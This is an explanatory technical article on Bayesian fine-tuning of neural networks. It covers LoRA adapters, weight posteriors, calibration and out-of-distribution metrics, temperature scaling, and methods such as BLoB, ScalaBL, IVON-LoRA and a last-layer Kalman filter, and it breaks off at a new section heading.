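# Bayesian uncertainty in fine-tuning and out-of-distribution generalisation

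## What would it mean for Bayesian fine-tuning to generalise better?

Bayesian fine-tuning is a family of methods for adapting a pretrained neural network to a task while tracking uncertainty about its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine the network's output. Ordinary fine-tuning takes a network that has already learned from a large general dataset, trains it further on a smaller, task-specific one, and produces a single setting of the weights. Bayesian fine-tuning produces a probability distribution over possible settings instead.

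Much of the interest in these methods comes from the hope that they will help under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from the data it was trained on. Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution, and inputs from any other are out-of-distribution (OOD). A distribution over weights might help with OOD inputs in three ways. The model could get more answers right, attach more accurate confidence to the same answers, or only detect that an input is unfamiliar. A method can achieve one of these without the others.

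### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. For a large language model the change therefore contains as many numbers as the model itself, and anyone who adapts the model to fifty tasks must store fifty full copies. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much smaller update. Their method leaves each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds a product of two thin matrices:

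$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which contain $r(d+k)$ numbers, compared with $dk$ in the full matrix. Hu and colleagues treat GPT-3's attention matrices as $12{,}288 \times 12{,}288$, so a rank of 4 gives 98,304 trainable numbers per matrix instead of about 151 million. $B$ starts at zero, so $BA$ is zero too and training begins exactly at the pretrained model. (Implementations also multiply $BA$ by a fixed constant, which the formula above absorbs.) After training, an engineer can add $BA$ to $W_0$ once and run the model at its usual speed.

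The pair $A$ and $B$ is a LoRA adapter. Hu and colleagues found that adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning on the models they tried, with up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters on GPT-3. Their small size suits Bayesian methods, since a distribution over a hundred thousand parameters is easier to approximate than one over a hundred million. A standard adapter has no such distribution. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) points out that its update is deterministic and does not capture uncertainty.

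### From one setting of the weights to many

Write $w$ for the trainable weights (with an adapter, the entries of $A$ and $B$) and $D$ for the fine-tuning data, a set of inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. A Bayesian treatment starts from a prior $p(w)$, which spreads probability over weight settings before any task data arrive. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that the network with weights $w$ gives to the observed labels, the product of $p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$ over all examples. Bayes' rule combines the two into the weight posterior:

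$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(D \mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}$$

Settings that fit the data well and were plausible beforehand get the most probability. To predict the label of a new input, the Bayesian model average takes the prediction of every weight setting and weights it by the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

Nobody can compute either integral exactly for a neural network. Practitioners approximate the posterior with one of several algorithms, draw a few weight settings from the approximation and average their predictions. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Bayesian adapters, used ten weight settings. With adapters, the posterior covers only $A$ and $B$. $W_0$ is frozen and treated as known, so the posterior doesn't directly represent uncertainty about what the network learned in pretraining.

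Point estimates use a single setting of the weights $w$ instead of averaging predictions over the posterior. Plain fine-tuning is maximum likelihood estimation (MLE), which picks the $w$ with the highest $p(D \mid w)$. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation picks the $w$ at the peak of the posterior, by maximising $\log p(D \mid w) + \log p(w)$. With a Gaussian prior of variance $\sigma^2$ centred on zero, $\log p(w)$ is $-\lVert w \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, which penalises large weights. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) describes MAP as the standard way to train neural networks. On a LoRA adapter, the penalty pulls the network back towards its pretrained state. MAP uses a prior, but it discards everything about the posterior except the location of its peak.

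Averaging over the posterior, instead of using only the most probable weights (MAP), can change a model's answer as well as its confidence, though the new answer isn't guaranteed to be correct. Suppose the posterior allows only three weight settings, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and a question has two possible answers, A and B. The most probable setting gives A a probability of 0.6, so MAP answers A. Each of the other two settings gives A a probability of 0.3. The average is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the Bayesian model answers B. The disagreement between the settings is epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which weights are right, and more data could reduce it. On a question close to the training data, all three settings might give A a probability of 0.9, and the average would then also be 0.9.

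### Kinds of shift

Most work on generalisation under shift concerns covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the rule from input to label, $p(y \mid x)$, does not. Izmailov and colleagues write the training distribution as $p_{\text{train}}(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ and the test distribution as $p_{\text{test}}(x)\,p(y \mid x)$.

Corruption is the simplest example. The test set CIFAR-10-C takes small photographs in ten classes and applies 18 kinds of noise, blur and other damage at five intensities, without changing the correct labels. In a change of domain, the test data come from a different but related source, as when a classifier trained on handwritten digits from MNIST is tested on photographed house numbers from SVHN. A third kind of shift removes a spurious correlation that held in the training data. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and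 nearly every camel on sand, a network can score well using only the background. When cows appear on a beach, the rule from the whole picture to the label still holds, but the background no longer predicts the label.

Many of these tests use artificial shifts, and a method that copes with artificially blurred images may not cope with data from a new hospital or country. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) therefore used WILDS, a collection of datasets whose shifts arose in real applications.

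Semantic shift is different because the new inputs belong to classes the model has never seen. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. Neither label is correct, so accuracy is not a meaningful measure, and the best the classifier can do is flag the image as unfamiliar.

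The rule that maps inputs to labels can also change. Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that no procedure can guarantee calibrated confidence on a new task using only labelled old data and unlabelled new data, without an assumption about how the labels behave. Two new tasks can have the same inputs but different labels, so confidence that suits one will be wrong for the other. This result also applies to Bayesian averaging, since its prior is itself an assumption.

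### The measures

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model's top-ranked answer is right. Confidence is the probability the model gives to that answer. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers given with confidence 0.8 are correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the disagreement. One sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins $S_1, \dots, S_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

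$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|S_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(S_m) - \text{conf}(S_m)\bigr|$$

Seligmann and colleagues also report a signed ECE, which drops the absolute value. It is negative when the model is mostly overconfident and positive when it is mostly underconfident. Errors of opposite sign in different bins cancel out, so the signed ECE equals overall accuracy minus mean confidence. A model that is overconfident on half its inputs and underconfident on the other half can therefore score zero, which is why they report the ordinary ECE as well.

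A low ECE is easier to get than it looks. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, note that a model can reach a perfect score by returning the overall frequency of each label for every input. If 70% of the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are "yes", a program that always prints "yes, 0.70" has an ECE of zero and is useless. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) closes this loophole. It is the average of minus the log probability that the model gives to the true label:

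$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) is better, and its expected value is lowest only when the model predicts the true conditional probabilities. NLL penalises confident mistakes heavily. Assigning the true answer a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, while assigning it 0.001 adds 6.9. NLL depends on both accuracy and calibration, so a fall in NLL alone does not show which improved.

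OOD detection does not depend on whether the model's answers are right. A detector gives each input an uncertainty score, such as one minus the model's confidence, and flags inputs that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more OOD inputs but also raises more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

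### Temperature scaling

Any claim that Bayesian fine-tuning improves calibration has a cheap rival. Before a classifier outputs probabilities it computes a raw score, or logit, $z_j$ for each possible answer $j$. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues introduced the technique in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) to correct overconfident networks. They chose the $T$ that minimises NLL on a held-out validation set. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with a hundred classes, this reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

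Temperature scaling cannot correct a wrong answer. If $z_i > z_j$, then $z_i/T > z_j/T$ for every positive $T$. The exponential preserves that order, and all the answers share one denominator, so $p_i > p_j$ at every temperature. The top-ranked answer and the accuracy therefore stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved a converse, that among linear maps of the logits used for recalibration, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes the model's predictions.

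Temperature scaling may shift an OOD detection score somewhat, even though it adds no knowledge about the input, because AUROC compares different inputs with one another. With two possible answers, rescaling applies the same strictly increasing function to every confidence, and Afrin and Shihab show that such a function leaves AUROC unchanged. With three or more answers, rescaling can change the order of inputs. For example, an input with probabilities of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125 has a higher confidence than one with 0.69, 0.31 and almost 0. At $T = 2$, the first input's confidence falls to 0.55 and the second's only to 0.60.

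Temperature scaling is weak because it relies on a validation set, which Guo and colleagues assume comes from the same distribution as the test data. A temperature that suits one distribution may not suit another. When Ovadia and colleagues fitted the temperature on clean images and tested on increasingly corrupted ones, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose significantly. Bayesian methods could do better here because temperature scaling uses one temperature for all inputs, whereas disagreement among weight settings can grow on inputs that the training data did not cover.

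### Three outcomes

Suppose a fine-tuned model answers 100 two-option questions from a shifted dataset and gets 70 right, with a confidence of 0.90 on each. All the predictions fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. A temperature of about 2.33 lowers every confidence to 0.72 and reduces the ECE to 0.02, but the same 30 answers are still wrong. By comparison, a different model gets 80 right but is still overconfident at 0.90.

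| Model | Correct answers | Confidence | ECE | Signed ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.76 |
| Same model, temperature 2.33 | 70 | 0.72 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.61 |
| Model with ten more right answers | 80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.54 |

The rescaled model has the lowest ECE of the three but ties for the lowest accuracy. Someone who reads "lower calibration error under shift" as "better generalisation" would therefore pick a model that makes ten more mistakes than the most accurate one. Detecting out-of-distribution questions is a separate ability. If the fine-tuned model also assigns 0.90 confidence to every familiar question, its confidence can't distinguish familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, and its AUROC is 0.5 both before and after rescaling.

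If the temperature were fitted on an in-distribution validation set where the model was 90% accurate, with the same confidence of 0.90, the fitted temperature would be 1 instead of 2.33, and the ECE on the shifted questions would stay at 0.20. Lowering the ECE to 0.02 requires labelled examples from the shifted data, or other information that the inputs have changed.

Accuracy under shift, calibration under shift and OOD detection need separate scores, because improving one can worsen another. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found that leading detection methods improved detection but reduced accuracy, which could drop sharply when the inputs contained even minor noise. Researchers also disagree about the goal. Some want a model to generalise to every covariate shift and to reserve detection for new classes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution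 Detection* (2026) argues against this because some covariate shifts damage an input so badly that the task no longer has a sensible answer. A model should still answer correctly when an image is lightly blurred and raise an alarm when it is ruined, but there is no agreed threshold between the two. A benchmark that rewards high uncertainty on all shifted inputs therefore favours detection over generalisation, even when the shift is mild.

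Testing whether Bayesian fine-tuning generalises better therefore means specifying which outcome improves, compared with what, and what trade-offs it involves. For accuracy, the natural comparisons are the MLE and MAP versions of the same adapter and the pretrained model before any fine-tuning. The pretrained model matters because on some datasets no fine-tuning method can improve on its accuracy by much. For calibration, the fair comparison is an MLE adapter with a fitted temperature, since temperature scaling alone often improves on the raw MLE adapter. A deep ensemble, a set of models trained independently from different random seeds, is a demanding comparison for all three outcomes because it averages predictions, as Bayesian methods do.

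Averaging over ten sampled weight settings takes ten passes through the network for every prediction, whereas a point estimate takes one. A deep ensemble of ten adapters also takes ten passes, plus ten times as much training and storage. Temperature scaling adds almost no computation, but it uses up labelled validation data, and a team with only a few hundred labelled examples may prefer to train on them.

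## How is a weight posterior tracked during fine-tuning?

Bayes' rule can take in data one batch at a time. Suppose batches $D_1, D_2, \dots$ arrive in order and, for any fixed weights $w$, are independent of one another. The posterior after $N$ batches then follows from the posterior after $N-1$:

$$p(w \mid D_{1:N}) \propto p(w \mid D_{1:N-1})\; p(D_N \mid w)$$

The posterior from the earlier batches acts as the prior, and the new batch supplies the likelihood. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2025) points out that if every step is exact, the result equals the posterior from all the data at once, so the most recent batch gets no extra weight. Ordinary gradient descent does not guarantee this. A network trained on one task and then on another often gets much worse at the first, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

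A neural network's weight posterior generally cannot be computed exactly, even after the first batch. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, a Gaussian prior leads to a Gaussian posterior, which a mean and a covariance matrix describe completely. A network's posterior has no such short description, so practitioners approximate it with a Gaussian. This approximation becomes the prior for the next batch, so any error carries over, and errors can build up over thousands of batches.

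Even a Gaussian posterior can be too large to store. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) trains a LoRA adapter with 3.77 million parameters for the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. The adapter's full covariance matrix would have about 7 trillion distinct entries and fill 28 terabytes at four bytes each. A method can instead keep a full covariance for a small part of the network, usually the last layer, or cover a whole adapter and ignore most of the correlations between its weights.

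Duffield and colleagues tried the recursion on a rank-8 adapter for the language model Llama 2, which they trained on successive episodes of book text. After each episode they fitted a Gaussian around the trained weights (a Laplace approximation) and used it as the prior for the next. If the covariance is diagonal, this prior adds a penalty $\sum_i (w_i - m_i)^2 / 2v_i$ to the loss, where $m_i$ and $v_i$ are the old mean and variance of weight $i$. The penalty for moving a weight is therefore larger the more precisely the earlier text determined it. Loss on the first episode stayed low while the adapter trained on three more, whereas under plain gradient descent it soon rose. Updating the posterior a handful of times is a milder test than updating it after every mini-batch.

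### A filter for the last layer

Marković, Heins and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate*, update a weight posterior at every mini-batch, but only for the last layer of an image classifier. The rest of the network, the backbone, has no posterior and turns an image into a list of features. The last layer then gives each class $k$ a score $w_k^\top x$, where $x$ holds the features plus a constant 1. With their largest backbone, DINOv3-Huge, $x$ has 1,281 entries. The posterior over each class's weights is a Gaussian with its own mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes.

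Their algorithm resembles a Kalman filter, a standard way of tracking a moving quantity, such as an aircraft's position, from noisy measurements. The filter alternates between predicting how the quantity has moved and correcting the prediction with a new measurement.

For the prediction step, Marković and colleagues assume that the best last-layer weights take a small random walk. Between one batch and the next, each weight moves by an independent Gaussian amount with variance $q$, the process noise. The mean stays where it was and the covariance grows:

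$$\Sigma_{\text{pred}} = \Sigma_{\text{old}} + qI$$

When the whole network is being fine-tuned, this assumption holds fairly literally, because each step changes the backbone's features and the last layer has to adjust to them.

The correction step needs more ingenuity, because the softmax function that normally turns scores into probabilities does not combine with a Gaussian prior in closed form. Marković and colleagues replace the label with separate yes-or-no questions, one per class. In this substitute model, the answer for class $k$ is yes whenever a hidden number $z_k$ is above zero, and $z_k$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean $w_k^\top x$ and variance 1. If $z_k$ were visible, the update would be ordinary linear regression. Since it isn't, the algorithm computes the expected value of $z_k$ from the current score and the label, then treats that value as a measurement:

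$$\Sigma_{\text{new}}^{-1} = \Sigma_{\text{pred}}^{-1} + X^\top X, \qquad \mu_k^{\text{new}} = \mu_k^{\text{old}} + \Sigma_{\text{new}} X^\top \left(\bar z_k - X\mu_k^{\text{old}}\right)$$

The rows of $X$ are the feature vectors in the batch, and $\bar z_k$ contains the expected values. If an image has a score of 2 for class $k$ and belongs to that class, its expected value is 2.06 and the weights hardly move, but if it belongs to another class, the expected value is −0.37 and the correction is large. New weights change the scores, so the algorithm repeats the two calculations, between 32 and 192 times per batch in the experiments with a frozen backbone. The updates require no gradients, and the means converge to a single answer.

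Because each class is a separate question, an image can belong to no class or to several, so the method conditions the final prediction on exactly one class being correct. The covariance is a cruder approximation. $\Sigma_{\text{new}}$ depends only on the features, so a batch reduces the uncertainty by the same amount whether its labels confirm or contradict the current weights. The update also reduces the uncertainty too much, because it gives every image the full precision of a visible measurement, which is 1 in these units. The curvature of the exact log-likelihood is only 0.64 at a score of zero, and 0.11 for a correct label at a score of 2.

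In *Kalman Filter for Online Classification of Non-Stationary Data* (2023), Titsias, Galashov and colleagues had already used a Kalman filter to track a last layer on a stream of data whose distribution changes over time. They treated the 0s and 1s of the labels as measurements with Gaussian noise. The newer update has the same form but replaces the 0s and 1s with the expected values of $z_k$. The newer method also computes predictions in closed form, while the older one needs random samples.

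To classify a new image, the filter of Marković and colleagues divides every class score by

$$t(x) = \sqrt{1 + q\lVert x\rVert^2 + x^\top \Sigma x}$$

This works like a temperature that varies by input and is higher when the features point in directions that the training data left uncertain. Like ordinary temperature scaling, it cannot change the top-ranked class. With a frozen backbone, the covariance can therefore improve calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, but any gain in accuracy has to come from the means.

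### Why the filter needs process noise

With a single weight, the whole recursion for the variance fits on one line. Precision is one over variance, and if each batch contributes precision $\kappa$, the variance after batch $m$ is

$$\Sigma_m = \left[\frac{1}{\Sigma_{m-1} + q} + \kappa\right]^{-1}$$

Suppose the prior variance is 1 and each batch adds $\kappa = 100$ to the precision. Without process noise, the variance after $m$ batches is $1/(1 + 100m)$, which approaches zero as $m$ grows. With process noise $q = 0.0001$, the variance eventually levels off above zero.

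| Batches | Variance, $q = 0$ | Variance, $q = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0013 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.00095 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00095 |

At first the added noise is negligible next to the variance. Once the variance is small, each prediction step puts back as much as the next batch takes away. Setting $\Sigma_m = \Sigma_{m-1}$ and solving gives the floor:

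$$\Sigma^* = \frac{q}{2}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{4}{\kappa q}} - 1\right)$$

For small $\kappa q$ this is close to $\sqrt{q/\kappa}$, which is 0.001 here.

Process noise also determines how quickly old batches lose influence. Each batch moves the mean a fraction $\kappa\Sigma_m$ of the way to the estimate that the batch alone would give. At the floor this fraction is about 0.095, so a batch from 20 steps ago has about a seventh as much influence as the newest. Without process noise, the fraction falls to 0.001 after 1,000 batches, and all the batches count equally.

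A variance of 0.00001 is correct if the model is right, the best weights don't move and all 1,000 batches contain fresh data. But Marković and colleagues make repeated passes over the same images and never reset the posterior, so every pass adds the precision from those images again as if they were new. On Flowers-102, which has 1,020 training images, the filter reached its best validation score after a median of 686 passes, so without process noise it would have counted each image 686 times.

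Process noise limits this double counting but does not remove it. The hyperparameter search for Flowers-102 gave $q = 0.0000952$ and a batch size of 256. With these values and the average feature sizes that Marković and colleagues report, the formula for the floor implies a posterior about as narrow as 7 to 16 copies of the training set would justify. The filter's covariance is therefore a discounted running estimate whose size depends on tuning as well as on the evidence.

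The best $q$ also depends on the length of training. In tests with one random seed per setting, Marković and colleagues found the best value to be about 0.00013 for a run of 781 steps, 0.000013 for 2,502 steps and 0.0000013 for 5,004. This roughly fits their derived rule that $q$ should fall with the square of the number of steps. When $q$ was about a hundred times too large, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) stopped improving halfway through the run and then got worse. In practice $q$ works much like a learning rate, whereas a true rate of drift would not depend on the planned length of training. Marković and colleagues call $\sqrt{qB}$, where $B$ is the batch size, the layer's effective learning rate.

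### Learning a Gaussian by gradient descent

An adapter's weights feed into many later layers, and no closed-form update exists for them. Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation by searching a family of simple distributions $\hat p(w)$ for the member closest to the true posterior. The family is usually Gaussian, with a mean $m_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each weight and no correlations between weights. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures closeness. $\text{KL}[a \,\|\, b]$ is the average of $\log a - \log b$ over draws from $a$, and it is zero only when $a$ and $b$ match.

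Nobody can compute the divergence from the true posterior directly, because it contains the intractable integral in Bayes' rule. An identity gets around this:

$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right] - \text{KL}\left[\hat p(w) \,\|\, p(w)\right]}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \text{KL}\left[\hat p(w) \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\right]$$

The left side does not depend on $\hat p$, so raising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) lowers the last term by the same amount. Apart from $\hat p$, the ELBO contains only the likelihood and the prior. Its first term rewards a good fit and favours a narrow distribution, since most random changes to well-fitted weights make the fit worse. Its second term penalises distance from the prior, and the penalty grows without limit as any $\sigma_i$ approaches zero. The best width for $\hat p$ balances these two effects. For a single weight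 with prior variance 1 and a quadratic log-likelihood of curvature 100,000, the best variance is 1/100,001, or about 0.00001, the same value the noiseless recursion reached after 1,000 batches.

Maximising the ELBO requires the gradient of an average over random weights with respect to $m$ and $\sigma$, the numbers that control the randomness. The reparameterisation trick makes this possible by drawing the randomness separately:

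$$w = m + \sigma\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

Once $\epsilon$ is drawn, $w$ is an ordinary function of $m$ and $\sigma$, so the chain rule gives the gradient for each. For example, if $m = 0.5$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = -1.2$, the network runs with $w = 0.38$. If the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is 2 at that point, the gradient for $m$ is 2 and the gradient for $\sigma$ is 2 × (−1.2) = −2.4. The gradient from a single draw is very noisy, but over many draws the gradient for $\sigma$ averages $\sigma$ times the curvature of the loss, so training narrows the distribution where the loss curves sharply and leaves it wide where the loss is flat.

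Leaving out correlations makes the approximation underestimate the variance of correlated weights. If two weights each have a true variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the best uncorrelated Gaussian by this measure gives each a variance of 0.19. This is the variance of one weight when the other is held fixed, and it misses the much larger range over which the two can move together. A single Gaussian also describes only one region of good weights, even if there are several.

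### BLoB and ScalaBL

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, applied this recipe to LoRA. BLoB, short for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation, gives every entry of the adapter matrix $A$ a mean and a standard deviation and leaves $B$ as a point estimate:

$$A_{ij} = M_{ij} + \Omega_{ij}\,\epsilon_{ij}$$

Only $A$ has noise because LoRA starts with $B = 0$, which cancels any noise in $A$. Adding noise to $B$ as well would make $BA$ fluctuate from the first step. The average of $BA$ would still be zero, but Wang and colleagues argue that training would then need an impractical number of samples per step unless the variance of $B$ started close to zero.

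Each training step draws weights, computes the loss on a mini-batch and updates $M$, $\Omega$ and $B$ by gradient descent. One noise draw per step is enough, partly because a technique called flipout randomly flips the signs of the shared noise for each example, so the examples in a batch don't all get the same perturbation. For prediction, Wang and colleagues average over ten draws.

BLoB's prior on the full weight matrix changes during training, whereas a textbook Bayesian prior is fixed before the data are seen. Wang and colleagues prove that a simple Gaussian prior on $A$ corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the full matrix, centred on the pretrained weights. The covariance of that prior depends on $B$, which changes throughout training. BLoB also reweights the KL term during training, which shifts the balance between fit and prior.

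ScalaBL, the method of Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, puts the distribution on far fewer numbers. It inserts a vector $s$ with $r$ entries between the two adapter matrices, where $r$ is the rank:

$$W = W_0 + B\,\text{diag}(s)\,A = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{r} s_i\, b_i a_i^\top$$

Here $b_i$ is the $i$-th column of $B$ and $a_i^\top$ is the $i$-th row of $A$. Only $s$ has a posterior, a Gaussian with $r$ means and $r$ variances, while $A$ and $B$ are point estimates. At rank 8, fine-tuning learns eight patterns of change for each weight matrix, and ScalaBL's posterior represents uncertainty only about how strongly to apply each pattern. For example, a sample with $s_1$ 10% above its mean applies the first pattern 10% more strongly. Every sample uses the same eight patterns, so the posterior cannot represent a quite different set of changes, even if the data are compatible with one. BLoB's posterior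 can do so to some extent, because each entry of $A$ varies independently.

*BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026), a more recent variant, uses a small extra network to make the size of the noise in $A$ depend on the input. This makes the method more flexible, but the weights then have a different distribution for every input, which is no longer a posterior given the training data alone.

### IVON

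BLoB and ScalaBL add trainable variances to the model and hand them to a standard optimiser. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, changed the optimiser instead. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses the second to scale its steps. Their optimiser, IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), replaces the average of squared gradients with an average $h$ of the estimated curvature. Apart from a correction for the early steps, one update goes as follows:

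1. Draw weights $w = m + \sqrt{v}\,\epsilon$ and compute the mini-batch gradient $\hat g$ at $w$.
2. Estimate the curvature as $\hat h = \hat g\,(w - m)/v$.
3. Blend $\hat g$ and $\hat h$ into the running averages $g$ and $h$.
4. Move the mean: $m \leftarrow m - \alpha\,(g + \delta m)/(h + \delta)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ the weight decay.
5. Set the variance: $v = 1/(\lambda(h + \delta))$.

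The second line relies on the same fact that BLoB uses to update its standard deviations, which is that the gradient times the noise indicates the curvature on average. A single estimate can be negative, so IVON adds a small term to the running average to keep the variance positive.

The last line is Bayes' rule for a single weight. Here $\lambda$ is normally the size of the training set and $h$ is the average curvature per example, so $\lambda h$ is the precision from the whole dataset. The precision of the prior is $\lambda\delta$. The variance is one over the sum of these two precisions.

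In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) trained adapters with IVON. Their method, IVON-LoRA, keeps a variance for every entry of both $A$ and $B$. IVON's starting variance is $1/(\lambda(h_0 + \delta))$, where $h_0$ is the initial value of $h$. The design resembles the one Wang and colleagues advised against, but it can fit the exception they allowed because a large $\lambda$ or $h_0$ makes the starting variance small.

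The same two settings can make the tracked posterior follow Bayes' rule less closely. Shen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to the size of the dataset except when fine-tuning on small datasets, and Cong and colleagues note that a larger value can stabilise training. For a given curvature, doubling $\lambda$ halves every variance, even though there is no new evidence. The average $h$ can also change slowly. With the decay factor of 0.99995 per step that Shen and colleagues suggest, $h_0$ would still have a weight of 78% after 5,000 steps, so the uncertainty reported after a short fine-tuning run would mostly reflect the initial setting.

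### Sequential updates and repeated passes

In their benchmark *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski and colleagues class BLoB and ScalaBL as "online" methods. Here "online" means that the methods learn the posterior during fine-tuning instead of after it, not that they update it recursively from one batch to the next. BLoB, ScalaBL and IVON-LoRA all refine one approximation over repeated passes through a fixed dataset. The benchmark's usual run of 5,000 steps, with four examples each, goes through the 640 training examples of WinoGrande-Small, a set of commonsense questions, about 31 times.

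Repeated passes over the same data do not narrow these posteriors the way they narrow the posterior of a filter without process noise. The objective is defined on the same dataset however many passes training makes. In IVON, $h$ is an average rather than a sum, so a second pass over the same examples leaves $\lambda h$ roughly unchanged.

A drawback of BLoB is that its intermediate states mean little. If it stops after 100 steps, its Gaussian is an unfinished approximation to the posterior given the full dataset, including examples it has not yet used. The last-layer filter can stop after 100 batches of new data and still have an approximate posterior given those batches.

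Any of the variational methods could handle datasets in sequence by using the Gaussian fitted to one dataset as the prior in the ELBO for the next. This suits IVON-LoRA because its Gaussian covers the whole adapter, but the old means and variances would have to replace the zero mean and single variance of its standard prior. BLoB is harder to adapt because its distribution over $A$ makes sense only together with the $B$ it was trained with, and its posterior doesn't include how tightly the old data constrained $B$.

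### Parameters and training cost

| Method | What has a distribution | Extra numbers to store | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer filter | All last-layer weights | $d(d+1)/2$ for $d$ features | 821,121 on DINOv3-Huge |
| BLoB | Matrix $A$ | One per entry of $A$ | About 1.6 million on Qwen2.5-7B |
| ScalaBL | $r$ scaling factors per matrix | $2r$ per matrix | 912 on Qwen2.5-7B |
| IVON-LoRA | Matrices $A$ and $B$ | One per entry of $A$ and $B$ | About 3.8 million for the same adapter |

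The filter's extra storage does not grow with the number of classes, so it compares well on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and badly on a dataset with 37. For adapters, Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues present ScalaBL's smaller storage as a practical advantage over BLoB when memory is short. The gap widens with model size, and on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B, BLoB adds about 5.3 million numbers and ScalaBL adds 2,064. The difference in bytes is still small compared with the size of the model. On the 7-billion-parameter model, BLoB's 1.6 million extra numbers take up about 6.5 megabytes, or 26 megabytes during training with their gradients and AdamW's running averages, while the frozen model takes up roughly 14 gigabytes.

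IVON needs no more memory than AdamW during training, since each keeps two running averages per weight. Sampling from the posterior later requires saving the variances along with the means, which doubles the size of the stored adapter. IVON also adds little time to each training step. On a consumer graphics card, Cong and colleagues measured 167 milliseconds per step for running the network and computing gradients, plus 1.0 millisecond for drawing the weights and 0.5 for the optimiser's update. BLoB and ScalaBL likewise need only one draw per step, though Cong and colleagues describe BLoB as needing more resources than ordinary LoRA and being harder to implement.

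For each batch, the last-layer filter factorises two matrices and then runs its inner loop for every class. The computation needed for the factorisation grows with the cube of the number of features. In full-network fine-tuning, however, most of the computation is in the backbone, and runs took 18 to 19 hours with the filter and with both gradient-trained last layers. The filter can also diverge. On Oxford Pets, about one in nine trials with the selected batch size and number of inner iterations did so, although all ten final runs finished.

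The methods differ more at prediction time. BLoB, ScalaBL and IVON-LoRA all need one forward pass per sampled set of weights, and ScalaBL's smaller posterior does not reduce that number. Using only the mean takes a single pass but discards the variances. The last-layer filter uses its full covariance with only one pass through the backbone, because averaging over the posterior reduces to dividing the scores by $t(x)$.

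## How is a posterior built from models already fine-tuned?

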